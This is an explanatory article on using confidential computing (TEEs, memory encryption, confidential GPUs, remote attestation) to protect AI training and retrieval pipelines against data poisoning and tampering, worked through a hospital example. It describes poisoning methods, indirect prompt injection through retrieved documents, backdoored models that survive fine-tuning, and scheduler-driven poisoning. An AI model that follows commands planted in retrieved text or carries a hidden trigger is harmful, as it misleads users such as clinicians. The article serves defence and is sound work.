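# Confidential computing as a protection for AI pipelines against data poisoning and tampering

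## How AI pipelines take in data, and how that data can be poisoned or altered

Confidential computing is a way of running programs on a machine whose owner the user does not fully trust. Encryption has long protected data on a disk ("at rest") and on a network ("in transit"), but an ordinary processor works on unencrypted data in memory, where whoever controls the machine can read or change it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), defines the field as protecting data while a program works on it ("in use"), by running that program inside a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated region of a processor or machine where outsiders should be unable to view or change the data in use, or to change the running code. These outsiders may include the machine's operating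 system, its hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones), its administrators and its owner. "Attested" means that the hardware can give a remote party signed evidence of which code is running.

Confidential computing is useful to organisations that train or run AI models on rented machines. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can otherwise read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. But AI systems also take in large amounts of material written by strangers, and isolating a program does not make the documents it reads more reliable. The dangers a trusted execution environment (TEE) can address depend on where the data comes from and who handles it on the way.

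### From web page to trained model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the first stage is to collect text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's web text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

Developers then clean the data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they turn raw data from many sources into one collection of plain text, remove duplicates, and filter for safety with simple rules. The JoyAI pipeline blocks domains already known to be malicious, keeps pages that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese, screens out prohibited content, and uses two more models to judge quality. These filters remove a lot of junk, but none of them checks a page's claims against the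 facts, so a well-written false page on an unremarkable domain has a fair chance of passing.

Labelling adds human judgement to the training data. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a typical sequence in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The system is first trained on internet text. People then write example answers for it to imitate, and compare pairs of answers so that a second model can learn what people prefer. These datasets are much smaller than the web text, but they may still come from many contributors, and NIST counts them among the places where poisoning can happen.

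During training, the program feeds the model an example x, compares the output f(x) with the desired output y, and computes a loss ℓ that measures the error. It then moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: θ ← θ − η∇ℓ, where η sets the size of the step. Repeating this over the whole dataset spreads each document's influence thinly across the weights, so an auditor can't trace it to a line of code. Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi warn in *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022) that a small malicious change to the training process can therefore do large damage that is hard or impossible to detect.

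At release, the developer either publishes the weights or keeps them and sells access over the internet. Another organisation may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of its own. Serving, or inference, means running the finished model on new inputs. The operator may later retrain the model on newly collected data, which starts the process again.

### From document to answer

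Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a language model with knowledge when a user asks a question, without changing the model's weights. The system ingests documents and splits them into chunks. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The system stores these vectors in an indexed database. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it too and fetches the nearest chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a reranking step, in which a finer model reorders the fetched chunks. The system then puts the best chunks in the prompt with the question, and the language model uses both to write an answer.

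*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides the steps up to the index, which engineers usually treat as one stage, into acquisition, preprocessing and indexing, because only acquisition handles documents straight from outside. The paper marks two trust boundaries, one where outside documents enter and stay in storage and another where retrieved passages join the prompt. The second boundary matters because, as NIST observes, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The model may therefore follow a sentence in a retrieved document that reads like a command, which is how indirect prompt injection works.

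An attacker can therefore steer the answer without altering the model or the user's prompt. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the field's central problem. Of the 64 attack studies it collects, 42 begin by planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies focus mainly on that stage, addressing the integrity and origin of the collection. These counts are weak evidence of how often real attackers do this, but they suggest where defences are thin.

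### A hospital group on a rented cloud

Suppose a hospital group wants both pipelines. It downloads a language model with published weights and fine-tunes it on its own discharge letters, records from a partner clinic, and sample answers its doctors wrote. It then uses the model in an assistant for ward staff. When a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a blood thinner for a patient with weak kidneys, the assistant searches medical guidelines, some from public websites and some from the group's pharmacy committee, and answers from what it finds.

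The group owns none of the machines, so fine-tuning and the assistant both run on a cloud company's servers, which other customers use at the same time. The patients' records must stay private, and the dose must be correct. Mo and colleagues note that the data owners, the model owner, the computation's host and the recipients of the results are usually different parties with no particular reason to trust one another, and that is the case here.

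### Poisoning and tampering

Poisoning means placing hostile content in training data or a document collection so that a model learns or outputs what the attacker wants. Tampering means altering data, code, weights or results without authorization after someone has accepted them as correct.

A guideline page on a blood thinner can be poisoned before a hospital accepts it or altered afterward. In the first case, an attacker sets up a website that resembles a medical society's and publishes a dose ten times too high. The hospital's crawler fetches the page, the filters pass it, and the index takes it in, all working as intended. In the second, the pharmacy committee approves a correct page, and some weeks later an administrator at the cloud company opens the stored file and adds a zero to the dose. The nurse reads the same wrong number either way. The hospital could in principle discover the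 alteration, because the stored file no longer matches the approved version. The same comparison would not reveal the poisoned page, because the stored file is exactly the one the hospital accepted.

The same two attacks are possible during training. The partner clinic can send forged records, which the fine-tuning program learns from as if they were real, or someone with access to the cloud storage can swap records after the hospital has checked them.

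Usage in the literature varies. NIST's "data poisoning" covers both inserting and modifying training samples, so it would include the swapped records, and NIST calls an attack on the weights "model poisoning". The distinction here between compromise at entry and compromise afterwards is closer to the one in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies. It tells organisations that use third-party data to make sure that the data is not compromised on ingestion and that nobody can compromise it later. The distinction matters because confidential computing can do far more to prevent later compromise than compromise on ingestion.

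*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider can get malicious content into a training set. One, split-view poisoning, exploits the fact that many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, from which each user downloads the images separately. When a domain name expires, whoever buys it can serve any image from the old address. The paper calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, and that $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets examined.

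Carlini and colleagues also described frontrunning, which exploits sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers undo vandalism within minutes on average, but snapshots of the site are made by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits a page just before it is copied gets the false text into the snapshot, where it stays even after volunteers correct the live page. The researchers showed that poisoning a web-scale dataset was cheap, but in 2023 they knew of no real attack that had done it.

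Split-view poisoning partly fits both definitions. It resembles tampering because the user receives a different picture from the one the dataset's maintainer approved. If the maintainer published a hash of the original (a short code that changes whenever the content changes), the user's software can detect the swap and discard the file. Without a published hash, the user has nothing to compare the malicious picture against and accepts it as the original, so in practice the swap works as poisoning. Hashes can't solve this for material taken straight from a web crawl because, according to the NSA guidance, there is no curated original whose hash anyone could have recorded.

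### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can do depends a good deal on where they stand in relation to the pipeline.

| Position | What the attacker can reach | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Public pages and uploads that the pipeline later collects | Someone publishes a false guideline online |
| Data partner | The records that the partner itself supplies | The clinic sends falsified records |
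| Co-tenant | Its own share of the same physical machine, and more if the separation between customers fails | Another cloud customer breaks out of its virtual machine |
| Infrastructure operator | The host: operating system, hypervisor, firmware and storage, often the hardware too | A cloud administrator edits a stored guideline |
| Insider of the pipeline's owner | Whatever the owner's staff may change, including data, labels and code | A hospital engineer adds a false document with a valid login |
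| Upstream supplier | Models, software libraries or hardware that others build on | The downloaded model arrives with a hidden behaviour |

The outside contributor is the weakest of these attackers. Carlini and colleagues assume a relatively unskilled adversary with little money, who can change only the content at a few web addresses. This adversary can still poison the data because the pipeline fetches that content automatically.

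ANSSI focuses on attacks on the machine. It says a co-tenant can in principle use only its own resources, while a malicious administrator can modify a customer's program before it starts and read or write its memory while it runs. Someone with physical access can also tap the connections between components. ANSSI also lists the chip's manufacturer, or anyone in the manufacturer's supply chain who can copy the private keys inside the hardware. These are upstream suppliers of the TEE, and the hospital cannot avoid trusting them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) adds a compromised peer for systems in which several AI agents pass work to each other, which does not apply to the hospital's assistant because it works alone.

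Model suppliers deserve more suspicion than they usually get. NIST cites research in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, survived fine-tuning by a later user or further safety training. However carefully the hospital fine-tunes its downloaded model, it could still deploy a model that contains the supplier's backdoor.

Changes made by insiders are the hardest to classify. If an engineer whose job includes adding documents adds a false one, that counts as poisoning, because the engineer had the authority to make the change. The same engineer would be tampering by quietly editing a page that the pharmacy committee has approved.

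The Consortium's threat model covers attacks on attestation protocols, cryptography and the host's software, as well as simpler physical attacks. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, attacks on the chip's supply chain, and attempts to take a service offline. Neither list includes hostile content that the pipeline's owner loads willingly.

### Five properties of data

People often call data "secure" or "trustworthy" when they mean one of several things. For example, the definition of data integrity that the NSA guidance borrows from the US intelligence community covers first how far data can be trusted because of its provenance and conformance with rules, and then whether anyone has changed it unexpectedly. These meanings are easier to discuss as five separate properties.

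*Confidentiality* means that unauthorised parties cannot read the data. The discharge letters need it, whereas a public guideline does not.

*Integrity*, in the narrow sense, means that nobody has altered the data without authorization since some reference point, such as the committee's approval. It does not cover anything that happened before that point.

*Freshness* means that the data read back is the latest version written. If the committee lowers the dose in March and a cloud administrator then restores February's file, the nurse gets the wrong dose even though the file is genuine and unaltered.

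*Provenance* is a record of where the data came from and what people or programs did to it. Anyone who checked it would see that the blood-thinner page came from a domain registered last week.

*Truth* is whether the content is correct about the world. The NSA guidance quotes a warning that content credentials, which are cryptographically secured records of a file's origin and edits, do not on their own let a reader determine whether the content is true. If the pharmacy committee misplaces a decimal point in the hospital's guideline, the assistant will give the nurse the wrong dose even if the hospital holds the latest, unaltered, fully documented version.

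## What hardware isolation stops the host from changing

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor assigns physical memory to each customer's virtual machine and can read and write all of it. A TEE still needs the hypervisor to allocate memory and processor time, but the hardware hides the contents of the TEE's memory from the hypervisor and blocks or detects most attempts to change them. The hardware does this by encrypting the memory and checking who owns each piece of it.

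### Memory encryption

Each confidential virtual machine has its own encryption key, which the hardware prevents the host's software from reading. The processor encrypts data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so programs inside the virtual machine work as usual. A cloud administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

Encryption alone provides confidentiality but not integrity or freshness. The ciphers that processors use for memory will decrypt anything, so if the administrator overwrites some encrypted bytes, the program reads garbage and gets no warning. The administrator can also save an encrypted block and later put it back at the same address, where it decrypts to the old data.

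A subtler attack uses address translation. The operating system inside the virtual machine (the guest) uses addresses that it treats as physical, and the hypervisor's nested page table translates them into real locations in memory. By editing that table, the hypervisor can give the guest page 90 of its document index when it requests page 12. Page 90 also belongs to the guest, so it decrypts correctly. AMD (2022) lists remapping, replay and silent corruption as attacks that remain possible when memory is encrypted but the host controls this table.

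### Checking who owns each page

SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, counters these attacks with the Reverse Map Table, a single table covering the whole host. For each physical page of memory, the table records which virtual machine owns the page and the address that machine uses for it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* describes the result as a one-to-one mapping between physical addresses and guest addresses. If the hypervisor tries to write to a guest's page, the processor checks the owner and blocks the write. If the hypervisor redirects a guest to the wrong page, for example by swapping page 12 for page 90, the guest's address doesn't match the recorded one and the processor raises a fault.

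The protection depends on the guest, which must accept each page once before using it and must not accept another page at the same address later. Otherwise, the hypervisor could substitute a fresh page for one with data in it. Singh, in slides for AMD, therefore attributes the protection to hardware and guest software together. In the white paper that introduced the design, AMD (2020) tells readers to treat each description as a goal rather than a promise. Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, have since attacked the way the chip sets up the table.

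Intel's equivalent, TDX, puts a program called the TDX module between the hypervisor and the guests. Intel signs the module, and the processor runs it in a special mode from a reserved range of memory that other software can't access. The module keeps the page tables for each guest's private memory. The hypervisor can call the module to add or remove a page, but can't edit those tables itself. According to Intel's *tdx module* repository, one bit in each guest address marks whether the memory is private or shared with the host, since the guest needs some shared memory to send and receive data.

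TDX protects the contents of private pages in one of two ways. In Intel's logical integrity mode, a one-bit tag marks memory as belonging to a protected guest and stops other software from using it. Cryptographic integrity mode adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value computed from the data and a secret key. According to a message on the Linux kernel mailing list, the memory controller computes a 28-bit MAC when it writes a line of memory and checks it when it reads the line back. If the check fails, the processor marks the line as poisoned, and using it causes an exception or shuts the machine down. A random alteration would pass about once in 268 million attempts (2^28). Intel (2025) gives the stored value as 29 bits, which presumably includes the ownership tag.

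These designs are weakest against replay, in which an attacker records encrypted memory together with its check value and puts both back later. Intel's white paper on TDX excludes replay by someone with physical access, so *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) overstates TDX's protection when it lists replay among the kinds of tampering that the hardware detects. A hypervisor can't replay memory with ordinary writes to a private page. TDX doesn't block such a write, but the write clears the ownership tag or leaves data that fails the MAC check, and the processor detects this when the guest next reads the line. Replay therefore requires equipment attached to the memory itself. Singh describes a similar limit for AMD's protection, excluding attacks on the data buses of a running system.

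| Platform | What it isolates | Confidentiality of memory | Integrity of memory | Freshness of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Yes | Against host software; early chips also detect physical changes | Against host software; early chips also detect physical replay |
| Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine | Yes | Against host software; cryptographic mode also detects some physical changes | Against host software only |
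| AMD SEV-SNP | A whole virtual machine | Yes | Against host software | Against host software only |

Early SGX chips kept a tree of counters over a small area of protected memory, which let them detect when someone had replaced a block's contents with an older copy. Intel dropped the tree from later server chips, which support far larger enclaves.

### Enclaves and whole virtual machines

SGX protects a smaller unit than TDX or SEV-SNP. A developer splits a program into a trusted part, the enclave, and an untrusted remainder, and the processor protects the enclave even from the operating system. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a complete virtual machine, including its operating system, from the host software beneath it. Arm's newer CCA design also protects complete virtual machines, which Arm calls realms.

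If the hospital group chose SGX for its assistant, its engineers would have to decide which functions go into the enclave and rewrite the program to match. They might put the document search inside and leave the web server outside. With TDX, they could move the existing assistant into a confidential virtual machine almost unchanged.

That convenience enlarges the trusted computing base, meaning everything that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For TDX, Intel's security specification for the Linux guest includes in this base the Intel platform, the TDX module and all the software inside the guest. The hospital's guest software includes Linux, the database, the graphics driver and any Python libraries the assistant loads. An attacker who exploits a database bug over the network is inside the boundary, where the memory protections do not stop them. An enclave contains less code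 that could go wrong, but it leaves more of the assistant exposed to the host.

### Extending the boundary to the GPU

Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which CPU memory encryption does not cover. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component does not automatically protect the rest of a pipeline. The path from CPU to GPU is an obvious gap, and the model's weights must travel along that path before the model can produce any output.

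NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 chip. The GPU starts in a protected state and sets up an encrypted session with its driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine. To send data, the driver encrypts it with AES-GCM, which also adds an authentication tag, and places it in a "bounce buffer" in memory that the host can see. The GPU collects the data, checks the tag and decrypts it. If the host alters the buffer, the tag no longer matches. Inside the H100, the data stays in a protected region that the host cannot access.

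Asad and Grunseid trace encryption on the B200, a chip from NVIDIA's later Blackwell generation. The encryption covers bulk transfers over PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU, and the commands that tell the GPU what to run. It also covers NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so eight GPUs running one model can exchange intermediate results without exposing them to the host.

The bounce buffers are slow. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 without it. Connecting several servers is harder still, because confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, so the data has to go through the processors at both ends.

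A newer standard called TDISP should remove this detour by letting a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card into its boundary, so that the device can read and write private memory directly over an encrypted link. Intel's implementation for TDX is called TDX Connect. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to reduce the overhead at its source, but they have no measurements because hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for the system they tested.

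Designers can also build the TEE into the accelerator itself. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2022), in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs*, added experimental extensions to a Graphcore chip. On a GPU, the driver and other software on the CPU direct the work, so their integrity matters too. Graphcore's compiler fixes the whole schedule in advance, so users can run a training job on the chip without trusting the CPU. Vaswani and colleagues measured less than 5% overhead on a development board. Their prototype left the links between chips unencrypted and therefore open to physical attack.

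### What the protection costs

The measured overhead ranges from almost nothing to more than a third of the throughput. The table combines Asad and Grunseid's tests on B200 chips with tests on the older H100 from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). All the tests ran in TDX virtual machines.

| Task and model | GPUs | Set-up | Cost of confidential mode |
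|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 4 B200 | Tuned software, long answers | 1.5% less throughput |
| Inference, MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200 | Tuned software, long answers | About 3% less throughput |
| Inference, Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | Patched software | About 1% less throughput, 6.5% at worst |
| Inference, Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Software as shipped | 34–39% less throughput |
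| Inference, Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests a second | 15.0% less throughput; first word 21.8% later |
| Inference, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests a second | 17.5% less throughput; first word 27.8% later |
| Training, dense model (41 billion weights) | 8 B200 | 16-bit numbers | Steps take 13% longer |
| Training, the same dense model | 8 B200 | 8-bit numbers | Steps take 24% longer |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model (43 billion weights) | 8 B200 | Tuned | Steps take 11% longer |

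Wang and colleagues report the H100 throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the throughput in confidential mode. The table divides it by the throughput in ordinary mode, as Asad and Grunseid do.

In confidential mode, the GPU's arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, and the delays come from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that each command sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and a model may need nearly 200 commands to produce one step of output. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the sequence in advance and submitted it as one command, the ratio fell to 1.04. The large loss on Qwen3-8B had a related cause. The GPU sat idle while the serving software waited for each new token to come back through the bounce buffer.

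Better software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. That overhead explains the 11–13% performance loss in training, and it varies with what users ask for. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens per answer and about 1% when it wrote 2,048, because reading the prompt takes the most traffic. The hospital's assistant reads long guideline passages and writes short answers, so if its model needs several GPUs, the hospital should probably plan for a loss closer to 14.4%.

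Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may well benefit from low overhead figures, but they also publish unflattering results. They did not measure attestation or start-up time, and they assumed the hardware was secure. Wang and colleagues used a rented Google Cloud machine with Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine, switched off. They did not trace the sources of the overhead. Unpatched software caused more overhead on the B200 than Wang and colleagues saw in any test on the H100, so the gap between the two studies may owe as much to software as to the newer chip.

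The performance penalty also depends on load. *EnclaveX (2026)* found that on an H200 it shrinks as batches and prompts grow. On the H100, however, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity on similar machines, then measuring the actual workload.

### Checking a GPU outside the boundary

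If a hospital can only rent a GPU without a confidential mode, it can still keep the main program in a TEE on the CPU and send the heavy calculations to the untrusted GPU, provided it can check the answers quickly. Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, and the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a fast way to check it in the 1970s.

Suppose the TEE sends the GPU two n × n matrices, A and B, and gets back C, which should equal AB. Multiplying the matrices again would defeat the purpose. The TEE instead picks a random vector r, each of whose entries is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and tests whether

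A(Br) = Cr.

The TEE first computes the vector Br and then multiplies A by it, so it never has to multiply two matrices.

If C is correct, the test always passes. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a non-zero entry somewhere, say d in row i and column j. Entry i of the vector Dr is then d times r_j, plus a sum that does not involve r_j. Whatever that sum is, at most one of the two possible values of r_j can bring the total to zero. A wrong answer therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. With k independent random vectors, it passes every test with probability at most 2^−k.

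For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the operator changes the 50 to 51. With r = (1, 1), the TEE gets A(Br) = (41, 93) and Cr = (41, 94), so it detects the change. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), so it misses the change. Two of the four possible vectors expose the error.

For matrices of realistic size, the check takes much less computation than the multiplication itself. With n = 4,096, ordinary matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion individual multiplications, while one round of the check takes about 50 million. Twenty rounds bring the chance of missing an error below one in a million and take roughly a seventieth of the original work.

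The TEE has to choose r after it receives C, or keep r secret until then, because an operator who knows r can design an error that passes the check. GPUs also round fractions, and the order of the additions affects the rounding, so an honestly computed result may fail an exact comparison. The TEE can have the GPU work in whole numbers, or it can tolerate small differences, which might let small alterations through. It also has to handle the steps between multiplications itself. The check doesn't provide confidentiality, because the GPU sees A and B, which for the hospital could mean numbers derived from patients' records.

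### An operator tries to alter the hospital's model

Suppose the hospital runs fine-tuning and the assistant in TDX virtual machines with the cryptographic integrity mode turned on, and uses B200 GPUs in confidential mode. A cloud administrator wants the assistant to recommend ten times the correct dose of a blood thinner.

The administrator cannot reach the weights inside the GPU, so the best opportunity to change them is while the assistant loads them. If the administrator changes a few bytes in a bounce buffer, the authentication tag no longer matches and the GPU rejects the data. If the hospital used an ordinary GPU, the administrator could change the weights there, but the Freivalds check would very probably detect the incorrect matrix products.

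During fine-tuning, the program computes adjustments called gradients from each batch of records. These travel between the GPUs over encrypted NVLink or sit in protected memory, so without the keys, the administrator can't alter them to favour the wrong dose.

The assistant's document index is in the virtual machine's private memory. The administrator can't remap its pages, because the TDX module controls the page tables. Someone with physical access might change the encrypted bytes in the memory chips, but the MAC would almost certainly fail at the next read and the assistant would probably crash. Ward staff would then have to look up the dose another way, which is better than reading a wrong one. As long as the hardware works as designed, the administrator can use only physical replay, which Intel excludes from its threat model, and whatever TDX deliberately leaves to the host.

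### What the host still controls

The hypervisor still controls the machine's resources. It decides when each virtual processor runs and can pause it or switch it off. Intel states that TDX does not aim to protect a guest from denial of service, and Singh likewise describes availability and scheduling as the hypervisor's responsibility on AMD systems. SEV-SNP can block forged interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle something else, but the host can still interrupt a guest whenever it chooses by taking the processor away.

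Everything that enters or leaves a TEE also goes through the host. Network messages and disk blocks cross shared memory, where the host can read, change, delay or drop them. Authenticated encryption protects the content of a message, but it can't guarantee delivery. Intel's Linux specification warns about attacks through the communication interfaces. For example, a malicious host might answer a disk request with malformed data that triggers a bug in the guest's kernel. The code that handles such replies has to treat the host as hostile, which ordinary drivers rarely did before confidential computing.

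### Poisoning a model by scheduling alone

Pausing a program normally doesn't change its answer, but *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020) showed that timing can affect the result of asynchronous training. In this method, several threads (parts of a program that run in parallel) train one model together. Each thread computes an update from its own small batch of examples and applies it to the shared weights without waiting for the others, so the final weights depend on when each update is applied. The differences do little damage if all threads run at similar speeds, but under SGX the untrusted operating system decides when each thread runs.

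The simplest attack exploits the learning rate η, which sets the step size. Developers usually reduce it as training goes on, and in these experiments it fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Without changing the records or code the owner approved, a malicious operating system can pause a thread early on, while it still holds the value 0.1, and wake it just before training ends. The thread then applies a step a hundred times as large as it should be. This can ruin the finished model, since no further training follows to repair it.

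To push the model towards a chosen answer, the attacker waits for an unbalanced batch. With ten equally common labels and batches of 64 examples, a batch has about six examples of each label on average. Over 200 passes through the data, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect one or two batches in which at least 30% of the examples carry the label the attacker wants. The operating system can detect such a batch without reading it by marking the memory pages that hold examples with that label as absent, then counting how often the enclave tries to access them. This works only if the attacker can tell which examples share a label. When the operating system finds a suitable batch, it pauses the thread processing it and holds back that thread's update until the end of training.

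The target was ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. An unattacked model was more than 90% accurate and chose each of the ten labels about 10% of the time. With two paused threads and batches of 64, the attacked model chose the attacker's label 26–37% of the time, depending on the label. Larger batches weakened the effect. With batches of 128 and four paused threads, the model chose the attacker's label 11–17% of the time.

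The researchers tested the attack in two parts and did not run the whole of it inside an enclave. On a machine with SGX, they used a simplified program, which did not really train a model, to show that an operating system could recognise a batch and hold back the right thread. They measured the damage outside SGX, using PyTorch (a standard machine-learning toolkit) and code that applied the malicious updates directly. Combining the two parts would take more engineering.

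Making the threads wait for one another after each pass through the data stops the attacks that rely on an old learning rate. Keeping the learning rate on a central server would have a similar effect, though Chiron, an earlier system for training inside SGX, left it with the individual threads. Neither measure stops a third variant, which combines many small, outdated updates and needs dozens to hundreds of threads. Defences that tolerate a few faulty workers don't help much either, because the operating system can interfere with every worker.

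The hospital can avoid the problem by training synchronously, which is the usual way to fine-tune a language model on several GPUs. All the GPUs finish their batches and combine their gradients before updating the weights, so a pause by the host delays the whole step without changing its result.

### Old files and missing updates

The assistant's index and fine-tuned weights have to survive a restart, so they have to be stored on disks that the host controls. Cybernetica's *Machine Learning on Confidential VMs* (2025) recommends encrypting data as it leaves the TEE, with a method that also detects changes when the program reads the data back. The program needs the same key after a restart. An SGX enclave can get a persistent key from the processor, but TDX has no such feature. Cybernetica suggests that a single organisation keep the key on its own premises and send it to the virtual machine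 each time the machine starts, once attestation has confirmed which software is running.

This kind of authenticated storage stops the cloud administrator from adding a zero to a stored dose, but not from restoring February's file after the March correction, because that file still has a valid tag from the hospital's own software. This is a rollback attack, and encryption alone can't prevent it.

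While the assistant is running, it can detect tampering with a large collection of files by keeping one short hash in its private memory. It hashes each file, then hashes those hashes together in pairs until a single value remains, the root of a Merkle tree. Changing any file or restoring an older version of it changes the root. But the root disappears from memory when the virtual machine stops. If the assistant saves it to the host's disk, the administrator can restore an older root along with the files that match it.

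A monotonic counter closes this gap. It is a number that can only go up, stored somewhere the host can't reset, such as a security chip or a server on the hospital's premises. If the counter is at 41, the assistant saves its next update as version 42, includes that number in the data covered by the authentication tag, and then raises the counter to 42. After a restart, it compares the saved files' version number with the counter. February's files might be version 35, so the assistant would refuse to load them.

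The assistant writes the files before raising the counter in case the machine crashes between the two steps. If it raised the counter first, a crash could leave the counter at 42 and the newest files at 41, which looks exactly like a rollback. With the files written first, a crash can at worst leave version 42 on disk and the counter at 41, in which case the assistant finishes the update. Whoever runs the counter can also block a restart, so the hospital needs a backup plan for that server.

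Counters don't protect against an update that never arrives. The administrator can let most of the committee's messages through and drop the one that lowers the dose. The assistant's files still match its counter because it has the latest version it received. If the committee signs its messages and numbers them sequentially, the assistant can detect the gap when a later message gets through, but not if the administrator drops every message from then on.

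The assistant therefore has to request the current guidelines itself. It can regularly send the committee's server a fresh random number, and the server signs a reply containing that number and the current version of the guidelines. The administrator can't reuse an old reply, because it would contain the wrong number. If no valid reply comes within, say, an hour, the assistant can stop answering questions about doses and refer the nurse to the pharmacy. The administrator can still cause that interruption by cutting the connection, but can no longer keep February's dose in use without anyone noticing.

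## What remote attestation proves

When the hospital's virtual machine restarts, it must request the key to its encrypted disk over a network that the cloud company controls. The same request could come from an ordinary server, or from a confidential virtual machine running altered software. Remote attestation lets the hospital distinguish its own machine from these before it sends the key. In the basic exchange that Sardar (2024) outlines, the data owner asks for evidence, the machine supplies it, and the owner then sends its secrets.

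### From launch to key release

At launch, the hypervisor copies the hospital's start-up image into private memory, and the TDX module hashes the contents and their positions. The result is the launch measurement, which the hypervisor can't edit afterwards. AMD's chips work similarly. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that runs AI features on private messages inside TEEs, in which the processor hashes the memory pages that hold the virtual machine's image.

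The start-up image may contain little more than firmware, so the software has to measure the rest as it loads. Before a component starts, the one already running hashes it and adds the hash to a register that the TDX module keeps:

register ← H(register ‖ H(component))

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can extend the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so an altered Linux kernel can't erase the firmware's record of it.

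The hospital's key server, which runs on the hospital's premises and acts as the verifier, now sends a challenge containing a nonce n, a random number it has never used before. Software in the virtual machine generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory, and computes the hash H(pk ‖ n) from the public key pk and the nonce. Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe this design in Cocos AI, their platform for joint computation in confidential virtual machines. The hardware copies the hash into a free field of the report without interpreting it.

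The hardware then signs the report. On AMD machines, the chip's security processor signs it with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from the versions of its firmware. On Intel machines, a special enclave signs it. The signature comes with a chain of certificates, each authenticating the key below it. The key server already holds the manufacturer's root certificate and follows the chain down to the key that signed the report.

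For the hospital's model server, the report would contain roughly the following.

| Field | What it contains | What the key server requires |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware versions | Versions of the TDX module and the processor's security firmware | No older than a set minimum |
| Launch measurement | Hash of the virtual machine's initial memory | A value on the hospital's list |
| Runtime measurements | Hashes of Linux, its start-up settings and the model-serving program | Values on the hospital's list |
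| Attributes | Settings of the virtual machine, including debug mode | Debug mode off, since it lets the host read memory |
| Report data | H(pk ‖ n) | The same value when the key server computes it |
| Signature and certificates | Intel's chain of trust | All signatures valid, no certificate revoked |

Let m stand for all the measurements, E for the hospital's list of expected values, v for the firmware versions and d for the report data. The key server's rule is then

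accept ⇔ (certificates lead to Intel's root) ∧ (signature valid) ∧ d = H(pk ‖ n) ∧ m ∈ E ∧ v ≥ v_min ∧ (debug off).

The key server encrypts the disk key with pk and sends it only if every condition holds. Only the matching private key can decrypt the message, so the cloud company can relay it but can't read it.

The GPU needs its own report. In Meta's system, the virtual machine fetches the GPU's signed report, compares it with reference values from NVIDIA, and shuts down if they differ. If the hospital builds the same check into its image, the image's measurements cover the code that checks the GPU, so the key server has to examine only the virtual machine's report.

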